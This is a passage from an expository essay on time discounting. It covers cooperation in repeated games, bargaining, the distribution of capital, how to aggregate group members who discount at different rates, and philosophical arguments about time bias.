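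The hyperbolic discounter who changed her mind about the 60 and the 100 also has these weights. An agent that faces this risk in each month ahead has the same weights today but doesn't change its mind. It values 60 in five months at 10 and 100 in six months at 14.3, so it plans to wait. If it reaches month five, its chance of surviving one more month has risen from ½ to 6/7, so it values the 100 at 85.7 and still waits. A hyperbolic curve measured on one day fits both agents, so telling them apart requires asking them again later.

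## How patience affects cooperation and bargaining

When agents affect one another, their discount factors influence what they can agree on and who benefits more from the agreement. For example, two companies that share a fishing ground both do better if both limit their catch, but each does even better by overfishing while the other holds back. Whether they cooperate depends partly on how much they care about later seasons.

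### The threshold for cooperation

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so in a single round each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Two self-interested players therefore each get P when they could each have had R.

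Now suppose the players repeat the game with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger.

1. Cooperating forever is worth R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ).
2. Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1−γ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, and therefore γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

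With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. A player with γ = 0.6 values cooperation at 7.5 and defection at 6.5, so the player cooperates. With γ = 0.4, the values are 5 and 5.7, so the player defects. The threat behind the strategy is credible because the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect too. No harsher threat is available, since any player can secure at least P by defecting. So no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round when γ is below the threshold.

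Both players have to meet the threshold. If one has γ = 0.9 and the other 0.4, the impatient player would defect, so the patient player has no reason to cooperate. In theory, a known last round also prevents cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. Defecting in the round before therefore can't change what happens next, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

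γ can also reflect the chance of another round. If players have a discount factor of 0.8 per round and the game continues with probability 0.6, their effective factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low for cooperation in the example. Longer gaps between rounds also lower the effective factor. Two people with a discount factor of 0.95 per year can cooperate if they meet once a decade (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) but not if they meet every twenty years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

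Present bias makes cooperation harder because the gain from defecting is immediate and the punishment comes later. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, analysed repeated games between players with a present-bias factor β. With grim trigger and the same payoffs, the condition for cooperation becomes γ ≥ 1/(1+β). A player with β = 0.6, like the homeowner who kept putting off her roof repair, needs a γ of at least 0.625.

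### The folk theorem and its limits

The folk theorem for repeated games has a version for two players with the same discount factor γ. For any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each more than they could guarantee alone, some equilibrium produces those payoffs if γ is close enough to 1. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.

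The theorem shows that patience makes many outcomes possible besides cooperation. If S = 0 in the example and Ann defects every second round while Bob always cooperates, Ann averages 4 and Bob 1.5. Bob could guarantee himself only 1, so if both are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection keeps him cooperating. Defection by both players in every round is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience.

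Patience can make a player easier to exploit. *Evolution of Impatience* describes a game in which a player decides whether to hand over a gift while an opponent decides whether to drown him in burning oil. A patient player gives in if the threat of future burning is credible, but a sufficiently impatient one ignores it. If handing over the gift lowers his payoff by 1 and refusing lowers it by 10 a round later, the threat works on any player whose discount factor γ is above 0.1.

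The players must also be able to find out who defected and respond. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) emphasises that cooperation in larger groups depends on what people can observe and which rewards and punishments they can use. A fishing company that can't tell whether its rival overfished or the stock had a bad year has trouble carrying out a grim trigger, however patient it is.

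### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters usually create a discount factor by having a computer randomly continue or end the game after each round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play the prisoner's dilemma for money. They set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and the chance of continuing. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the games.

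| R | Threshold for cooperation | Threshold against a half-and-half opponent | Cooperation at γ = 0.5 | Cooperation at γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

When γ was below the threshold for cooperation (R = 32 and γ = 0.5), cooperation fell from 29% in early games to under 6% in later ones. When γ was above the threshold, cooperation rose only from 39% to 50%. The theory therefore predicted failures of cooperation well, but was much less accurate in predicting successes.

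The threshold (T−R)/(T−P) assumes that a player is sure of the partner's strategy. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect also risks getting S in the first round. This player does better with grim trigger only if γ ≥ 1 − (R−P)/(T−S), which gives the higher thresholds in the table. Cooperation rose with experience from 47% to 71% when γ exceeded the higher threshold, and fell from 31% to 22% when γ lay between the two. With γ = 0.75, a student had to believe that at least 81% of partners would cooperate for cooperation to be worth trying when R = 32, but only 16% when R = 48.

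People also need experience before the chance of continuing has much effect. In the students' first game, 34% cooperated at R = 32 whether γ was 0.5 or 0.75. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from such experiments, covering 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. For one typical set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of continuing from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Longer games don't fully explain the effect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a known last round, and found more cooperation when the end was random.

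In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) studied waiting itself by having subjects make all their decisions in one sitting but paying out the rounds either a week or a month apart. Subjects paid weekly cooperated more than those paid monthly. Delaying the first payment, which weakens or removes present bias, also increased cooperation.

### Dividing a cake

Players who can make binding agreements don't need threats of defection, but they still have to divide the gains. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a cake of size 1. If the other player accepts, the game ends; otherwise, that player makes the next proposal one period later. The players have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and disagreement hurts them only by causing delay.

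Let x be the share that player 1 gets when she proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when he proposes.

1. If player 2 rejects, he can get y one period later, which is worth γ₂y now. Player 1 offers him exactly that, so x = 1 − γ₂y.
2. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − γ₁x.
3. Substituting gives x = 1 − γ₂(1 − γ₁x), and therefore x = (1−γ₂)/(1−γ₁γ₂).

If γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5, player 1 gets 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91 of the cake. With the discount factors reversed, she gets only 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18, even though she still makes the first offer. The less patient player gets less because a delay reduces the value of the cake more for that player. In the first case, player 2 could reject his 9% and claim 18% a period later, but at γ₂ = 0.5 that is worth only 9% to him now. Player 1 knows this and has no reason to offer more. They agree at once, but their shares still depend on how much each would discount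 a delay.

If both players have the same discount factor γ, the proposer gets 1/(1+γ) of the cake. That is 67% at γ = 0.5 but only 53% at 0.9, so the advantage of going first disappears as the players become more patient. Being more patient than the other player still helps when offers follow each other quickly. As the time between offers approaches zero, player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁+r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the players' discount rates. In this limit, someone who discounts at 2% a year gets 75% of the cake against someone who discounts at 6%.

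Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I* that any split between two players could be an equilibrium if they could make empty threats, such as refusing anything below 80% when accepting 79% would be better than waiting. He proves that only one division remains once such threats are excluded. This result does not hold with three or more players. Ray describes an equilibrium in which one player keeps the whole cake, and anyone who proposes a different split gets nothing because the others promise the whole cake to whoever rejects that proposal. With three players, this works whenever the discount factor γ is above ½.

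Real bargainers respond to patience less than the formula predicts. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), 348 students bargained in pairs over $50 by alternating offers. Each rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. Players with the weekly delay opened by asking for 54.1% on average, compared with 52.1% for those with the monthly delay. The difference was statistically significant, but the appeal of an equal split mattered more, and about half of all opening proposals divided the money equally. When the researchers added a week's wait to every payment, even after an immediate agreement, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

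### Trading early gains for late ones

A difference in patience can also help both sides. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that players with different discount factors can often reach payoffs that no equally patient pair could. They do this by giving the impatient player more early on and the patient player more later. One unit now is worth 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 units next round to a player with a discount factor of γ = 0.3, but only about 1.1 to a player with γ = 0.9. If the patient player gives the other a unit now and gets two back next round, both gain.

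Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this in the laboratory. In each round, two players could coordinate on an outcome that paid 6 points to one and 1 to the other, or on the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The discounted sums for three plans show what a pair with factors of 0.3 and 0.9 stands to gain:

| Plan | Impatient player (γ = 0.3) | Patient player (γ = 0.9) |
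|---|---|---|
| Take turns, patient player first | 3.1 | 36.3 |
| Take turns, impatient player first | 6.9 | 33.7 |
| Impatient player gets 6 for two rounds, then patient player gets 6 forever | 7.9 | 50.5 |

Both players do better under the last plan than under either way of taking turns. The 204 participants could chat before each game, and Agranov and colleagues used a separate chance of continuing for each player as the discount factor. Among pairs with factors of 0.3 and 0.9, 93% of games followed a plan of this type, usually with two or three early rounds for the impatient player. When both players had a factor of 0.9, they took turns in 91% of games. Pairs with factors of 0.3 and 0.4 disagreed less often about who should go first than pairs in which both had 0.3, because they usually let the more impatient player start.

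Some such plans are unstable. In this game the impatient player has no reason to abandon the deal later, because 1 point a round is better than none. But in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient player might let an impatient one exploit her for ten rounds in return for exploiting him forever afterwards. From the eleventh round he would get 0 by keeping the agreement and could guarantee himself 1 by defecting, so he would break it then. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that many plans fail for this reason however patient both players are, so the folk theorem doesn't apply unchanged to players with different discount factors.

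### Who ends up with the capital

People can make the same exchange by buying and selling capital. When an impatient household sells shares to a patient one and spends the money, it consumes more now and the patient household consumes more later. Ramsey conjectured that in the long run this would divide society into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that if such an economy reaches a steady state, capital is divided in this way.

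When consumption has stopped growing, the Ramsey rule reduces to r = δ, where r is the interest rate and δ is the rate of time preference. A single interest rate can't equal several different rates of time preference. Suppose three households have δ = 2%, 4% and 6%, and capital earns 5%. The first two save and the third spends its wealth. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once the return is below 4%, the second household also starts to spend its wealth. The process stops when the return reaches 2%. By then the first household owns all the capital and the other two live on their wages. The result would be the same if the rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point, though it would take longer.

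Mitra and Sorger (2013) strengthened the result in *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*. In their model of an economy whose households cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever the starting point. This conclusion depends on a fixed set of households that live forever. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people arrive who own nothing and whose interests the existing households ignore. Depending on the circumstances, either the most patient still end up with all the capital or some less patient people keep a share. Newcomers without capital reduce capital per head, which can keep the interest rate high enough to make saving worthwhile for more than one group.

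### Consent and people not yet born

Everyone in these examples accepts the arrangement at the start and prefers it to the alternatives on offer. Forbidding the trade between the patient and the impatient player would leave both worse off by their own ranking. An impatient household that ends up without capital got to consume more in the early years in return. This is a serious argument that the outcome is fair, and the participants in the coordination experiment seem to have accepted it. Fewer than 5% of those in the group with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9 mentioned fairness when explaining their choices.

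The strength of the argument depends on why the impatient player discounts. In the experiment, a factor of 0.3 meant a 70% chance of dropping out after each round, so it was sensible to take the points early. If the factor only reflects taste, the same person still plays the late rounds, receiving 1 point in each while the other receives 6. Over twelve rounds, the impatient player would collect 22 points and the patient one 62, whereas taking turns would have given them 42 each. An observer who counts all rounds equally could reasonably object to this split, even though the player agreed to it in round one. Need is another common reason for impatience. A worker with rent due on Friday accepts a low offer from an employer who can wait, and the worker's consent doesn't show that their starting positions were fair.

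Consent also covers only the people who gave it. In practice, the "household" in Becker's model is a family, and the grandchildren who inherit nothing had no part in the decision to spend.

People not yet born are in a weaker position than any of these players. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates because the other will respond to defection by imposing P. A generation that empties a fishery and dies before the shortage gets T and never faces P, so the threat of punishment can't restrain it at any value of γ. Future people also can't refuse an offer. In Rubinstein's game, the proposer takes the whole cake when the responder places no value on later payoffs (γ₂ = 0).

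Neighbouring generations overlap, so children can refuse to support parents who left them too little. A long chain of generations could sustain a custom of conservation this way, with each generation rewarding the previous one for following it. But a custom of using everything up can sustain itself just as well, and someone born in 300 years can't influence which custom people adopt today. Self-interested bargaining therefore gives distant generations little protection, and what they receive depends largely on whether people alive now care about them or accept a duty towards them.

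## Combining people who discount at different rates

A couple with joint savings, a government planning a dam and a household robot with two owners must each settle on one plan for people who may differ in patience, whereas participants in a repeated game or a market each make their own choices. Differences in patience can be reasonable. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which gives her more reason to save.

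### Averaging

The simplest way to combine discounters is to average the weights they give to each year. Suppose a group counts two members equally, one who discounts at 1% a year and one who discounts at 7%. For a benefit ten years away, their weights are 0.905 and 0.508. The average is 0.707, the weight a single person would use at a rate of 3.5%.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average | Equivalent yearly rate | Patient member's share of the group's weight |
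|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.0012 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.0000013 | 0.068 | 1.35% | over 99.99% |

The equivalent rate falls because the impatient member's weights shrink so fast that the patient member decides almost alone how the group treats the distant future.

Equal weights here mean that a unit of wellbeing this year counts the same for both members. This gives the patient member more influence overall, because her weights on all years add up to 101, while the other member's add up to about 15. The group could instead scale the weights so that the two totals are equal. The equivalent rate is then 6.2% over one year and still falls as the period gets longer, to about 3% over 100 years and 2% over 200.

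A falling rate makes the group time-inconsistent, even if every member is consistent. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 chooses between 10 units of wellbeing each today and 15 each tomorrow. Adding up their valuations gives 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the 10 instead.

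If the members' discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1+t), the simple hyperbolic formula. The group then behaves like a single hyperbolic discounter, although each member discounts exponentially. An economist who fits one "representative" consumer to data from a mixed population can therefore find a present bias that no individual has.

### Work and play

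Pitis uses an example to show how much harm this inconsistency can do. An agent has two objectives, work and play, and spends each day on one of them. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and play rewards have a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, and work rewards have a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted sum of play rewards to its discounted sum of work rewards.

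| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5/(1−0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3. Playing tomorrow as well would gain 0.25 and give up 0.27, as valued today. But tomorrow the figures will be 0.5 and 0.3 again, so an agent that replans each day ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

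Foresight may not help, because an agent that expects to play on all later days whatever it does now still gains 0.2 by playing today. One response is to treat the agent on each day as a separate player and look for an equilibrium among them, much like Strotz's consistent planning. This gives the agent a plan it will follow, but not necessarily a good one. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) develops this approach for groups that must decide when to stop something. In the example of work and play, playing every day is an equilibrium. Playing once and then working is another, if one more day of play would lead to play forever, because working is then worth 3.00 on each later day and playing is worth 1.00.

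The plan worth 3.20 also requires memory. The agent's situation is the same every day, so it can play exactly once only if it remembers having played. With Markovian rewards, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Here that policy is either playing every day or working every day, so no Markovian reward can make playing exactly once better than both.

### Why fixed weights fail

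Pitis proves that the problem is general. He places four conditions on the group's ranking of plans:

1. Expected utility: the ranking is complete and transitive, small changes in probabilities never make it jump, and mixing two options with the same third option at the same odds doesn't reverse their order.
2. Time consistency between today's ranking and tomorrow's.
3. Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
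4. Generality: the method works for any members, including members with different discount factors, and each member's preferences make some difference.

The members' own preferences satisfy the first two conditions. Pitis proves that no group ranking can satisfy all four conditions if there are at least three policies, none of them a random mixture of the other two.

The proof starts from a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the group's value is a weighted sum of the members' values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. Two plans that begin with the same action will differ in value tomorrow by d₁ for member 1 and by d₂ for member 2.

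1. Each member discounts the difference with their own factor, so the group's difference today is w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂.
2. If the group is time consistent, it has a factor γ of its own, and today's difference must also equal γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).
3. Choose plans between which member 2 is indifferent and member 1 is not. Then d₂ = 0, and the two expressions are equal only if γ = γ₁. Reversing the roles gives γ = γ₂. The group's factor must therefore equal both members' factors, which is impossible if they differ.

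Pareto indifference is a weak requirement that even lets the group count a member's preferences negatively, an option Pitis keeps open for cases such as a sociopath's wishes. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and Pitis asks whether there might also be a correct time preference for everyone to share. If there were, the group could remove the conflict by applying it to all members, but it would then be overriding how they actually discount.

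Economists had already found the same conflict in other settings. Jackson and Yariv study groups whose members all experience the same stream, with no lotteries. They require unanimity (the group prefers a stream if every member does) and a stationary group ranking. They prove that a smooth group value function meeting these conditions must use one member's discount factor, and that this member is a dictator if all the factors differ.

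A compromise discount factor can fail even in a group of two. Suppose one member has γ = 0, the other has γ = 1, and the group uses the average, 0.5. Someone offers to add 1 unit now, take away 6 next period and add 6 the period after. The impatient member gains 1, and so does the patient member, since 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. The group calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses an offer that both members want. Less extreme factors can produce the same conflict, but these keep the arithmetic simple. With only two periods, the average factor never violates unanimity.

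Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for people who each have their own consumption. It shows that a planner who respects the Pareto condition can have stationary preferences only if all individuals discount at the same constant rate. Requiring the same rate leaves every other condition in place, but the planner can then serve only people who are equally patient.

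Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters in which majority voting produces a cycle, so the voter with the median discount factor doesn't always decide the outcome. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses from two changes to a stream.

| Option | Change in periods 0, 1 and 2 | Voter with γ = 0 | Voter with γ = 0.5 | Voter with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
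| A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Majority voting over consumption streams can be intransitive. One majority can prefer stream B to A, another C to B, and a third A to C. If no majority shares the same discount factor, such a cycle always exists among some streams. It can't arise if any two available streams differ only by moving consumption in one direction, for example from earlier to later.

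### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between sets of payoffs for groups of three people. Each choice determined another participant's pay, not the chooser's. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and the exchange rate between tokens and money set each group member's discount factor.

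In one pair of choices, two group members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents in every case. The planner first chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and then between the same amounts one period later.

| Choice | Payoff at γ = 0.2 | Payoff at γ = 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in the first period | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 in the second period | 32 | 144 | 176 |
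| 105 in the second period | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 in the third period | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A planner who maximises the sum of payoffs takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, as more than a third of the participants did. Across all such choices, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one person was time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the sum of payoffs, while the rest also disliked inequality to some extent.

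Participants in this experiment never had to wait, and the main sessions showed them the final payoffs instead of the tokens and factors, so the results reveal little about how people feel about delay. Extra sessions with tokens gave very similar results. The experiment does show that ordinary ideas of fairness and efficiency, applied one choice at a time, produce the reversals that the theory predicts. When a participant always chose the larger sum, the researchers classified the result as present bias, even though the participant was following a single rule throughout.

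### Letting the weights change

The second step of Pitis's proof uses the same weights tomorrow as today. Pitis avoids the problem by letting them change. After every time step, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's own discount factor. In the work and play example, both weights start at 1. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, as in the original plan, so the agent works that day and every day after. By the eleventh day, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work.

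The reward for playing now depends on what happened before, so it is no longer Markovian. An agent could store its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis shows that storing one extra number per objective is enough. The method doesn't determine the group's discount factor, which he leaves open as a question about values.

If the members' factors are constant, the adjusted weights depend only on how much time has passed. The method then amounts to giving up time invariance, the requirement that the group rank future streams the same way at every date. The economics paper *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) derives time-consistent group preferences from utility weights that change over time. Millner and Heal argue that such preferences are a viable option for society. If individuals are ordinary discounters, their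 choices give no evidence about whether society should keep time consistency or time invariance. Millner and Heal think keeping time invariance is often the worse choice.

But changing the weights has the odd consequence that two groups with identical members and prospects will choose differently today if one started planning ten years earlier. If the members discount at 1% and 7%, the impatient member of the older group now has 56% as much weight as the patient one, while the members of the newer group have equal weight.

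Members who trade with each other produce the same shift. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that divides its income efficiently among its members in every period. Each member's share depends on their original weight multiplied by their discount factor for the time elapsed, which is Pitis's adjustment. The group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted toward those who tolerate changes in consumption better. It falls over time if people become more tolerant of such changes as they become richer, a common assumption in economics.

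In one of their examples, two people discount at 5% and 20%, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is only 0.1, so neither much minds uneven consumption over time. The group's rate falls from 19.5% in year 7 to 5.2% in year 12, because nearly all consumption shifts from the impatient person to the patient one between those years. With the same starting weights and η = 1, the rate falls more slowly, from 17% at the start to 12.6% after nine years and 5.6% after thirty. A project that pays off in year 40 would mostly benefit the patient person, so the group should discount it at close to 5%.

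Gollier and Zeckhauser keep efficiency but give up a constant group discount rate. They also assume that everyone commits to the whole plan at the start, so later selves have no say in it. Pitis's adjusted weights depend on the same assumption. After 100 years, the member who discounts at 7% has 0.3% of the weight in the group's decisions, and this share keeps shrinking. If the member is a family, as in Becker's model, its descendants inherit this share without having agreed to it. Pitis concludes that full time consistency makes the first period a dictator over all later ones.

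### Giving later decision-makers a say

If the decision-maker in each period is treated as a separate person and every one of them gets some weight, the weights must add up to a finite total over an endless future. As long as the values are bounded, the early periods then dominate the total, just as they do in a discounted sum. Maximising the long-run average violates the Pareto condition here too. The agent in the work and play example would work every day and get 3.00, although playing on the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later day.

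Pitis looks for a compromise similar to that of Chichilnisky, who wanted neither the present nor the future alone to determine the choice. His simplest version resets the weights every N steps, and each reset brings another day of play. The first decision-maker still loses little, because a day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth 3.09 to it, more than working forever.

His preferred version, historical discounting, changes the weights gradually. Let m be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much influence past decision-makers keep. At each step, the new weight on objective i is

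m × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1−m) × (the weight today's decision-maker would choose),

where γ is the group's factor. With m = 1, the first decision-maker rules forever, and with m = 0 each one decides alone.

Pitis tries this in a version of work and play in which tastes change. Over the first ten days, the agent gradually stops wanting to play every day and starts wanting an occasional day off instead. A day off is worth 0.5 if there was no play on the previous nine days and nothing otherwise, and the agent discounts it with a factor of 0.9. The table gives the value of the resulting behaviour, judged by the agent's preferences on the first day.

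| m | What the agent does | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10th day | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10th day | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10th day | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10th day | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10th day | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10th day | 3.198 |
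| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With m = 0.98, the first decision-maker loses less than 0.1% of the value of its ideal plan, and later ones eventually get the days off they want. The agent gives up some time consistency, since it abandons the plan to work forever. The first decision-maker loses so little because it cares little about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, only 0.5% of the weight on work falls after the first 50 days. With a factor of 0.999, 95% would, and handing over control at that point could leave the first decision-maker much worse off.

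Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, take later generations' preferences into account while keeping a constant discount factor. Their planner must follow a preference only if every person in every present and future generation shares it. Even if everyone alive now wants to use up a resource, the planner can refuse because those born later would object.

This weaker duty removes the need for a dictator because each new generation gives full weight to its own period. Suppose every generation consists of two people who get wellbeing from the same things but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and the planner wants to use γ = 0.9.

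1. The planner gives each person in the present generation a weight of ½. Together they give the next period a weight of 0.65, but the planner needs 0.9. The next generation supplies the missing 0.25.
2. For the period after that, the present generation contributes 0.445 and the next one 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625. The planner needs 0.81, so the generation born in that period supplies the remaining 0.2025.
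3. The planner continues in this way, and every generation receives a positive weight.

Without the later generations, the planner would need a discount factor of 0.65 for one period and about 0.667 per period (the square root of 0.445) for two, so no constant factor fits both.

If everyone gets wellbeing from the same things, the planner's discount factor only has to be higher than that of the least patient person. Feng and Ke's main result is that in the more realistic case where tastes differ, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person if the horizon is long enough. For example, if only the patient person cares about forests and only the impatient one cares about concerts, all the weight on future forests comes from the patient person and their descendants. The patient person alone gives next period's forests a weight of 0.8, and adding descendants can only raise it,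 so the planner's factor can't be below 0.8.

Feng and Ke take this as support for a rate of pure time preference close to zero. The result rules out high rates, but it depends heavily on the most patient individuals. In a country of millions, one person who discounts at 0.1% a year would force the planner to use a rate below 0.1%. The result also leaves the planner free to choose any discount factor between the limit and 1, and this choice determines how much weight later generations get. In the example with γ = 0.9, every generation counts, but each gets less weight than the one before.

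Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, considers planners who disagree about how to discount but accept that they may change their minds. He proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the distant future, even though each still recommends their own theory. In an example with two planners, one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 7%, and each has a 2% chance every year of adopting the other's view. Each planner values next year's prospects by the view they expect to hold then. Over long horizons, both discount at about 2.4% a year, because a planner's current view has less bearing on the view they will hold further in the future. Averaging the planners' discount factors would instead bring the group's long-run rate down towards 1%.

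To reach this agreement, the two planners give up certainty about their own values, so a planner who is sure they will never change their mind has no reason to accept it. Later views count only to the extent that today's planners expect to adopt them. The agreement covers only the long-run rate, so the planners would still disagree about a project that pays off in five years.

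## Moral arguments for and against discounting wellbeing

The methods for combining discounters in a group take each member's rate of pure time preference, δ, as given, but moral philosophers ask whether anyone should have a positive rate at all. The dispute differs for one person and for many, because someone who neglects her own old age bears the consequences herself, while a generation that neglects later ones leaves the consequences to other people.

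### Caring less about one's own future

Suppose a patient can have one hour of pain at the dentist's today or two hours in a year's time, when she is certain to be alive and will feel the pain just as keenly. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it unreasonable to choose the two hours only because they come later. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) quotes his view that "the mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment's experience than another's. Sidgwick allowed for uncertainty, writing that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute if he could be equally sure of them.

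Sidgwick's claim rests on the principle that a rational person ignores differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another. Podgorski illustrates it with a man who hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Most people find this absurd, and if the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse operation, the fact that it happens later may be no reason either. But followers of David Hume hold that basic preferences don't need reasons. They can criticise preferences that contradict each other, but this man's don't.

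According to a review of *Time Biases* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan bases her defence of equal concern for all times largely on two principles. A rational person always prefers that her life from now on go as well as possible, and arbitrary differences don't affect her preferences. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who accepts this case against favouring the near future should also stop favouring the future over the past. Derek Parfit had illustrated how strange that would be with a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour painful operation later today. Most people would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. Greene and Sullivan would count this preference as a mistake, but a reader who is surer of the preference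 than of the principle could instead conclude that timing sometimes matters.

Caring about the future and the past differently can lead people to choose things they could predict they would regret. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, describes a man called Ben who discounts future doughnuts steeply but values present and past ones equally. If his discount factor is 0.4 per day, on Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4 to him, to two on Wednesday, worth 0.32. On Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, and he could have predicted this regret on Monday. Greaves considers this less serious than a hyperbolic discounter's reversals, because Ben never tries to undo his own plan.

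Parfit also offered a better reason for discounting than distance in time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people have reason to care specially about their future selves partly because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that last from one time to another. Fewer of these connections survive over longer periods, so a person may reasonably care less about their more distant future. Parfit described this as a discount rate on the weakening of the connections, not on time itself.

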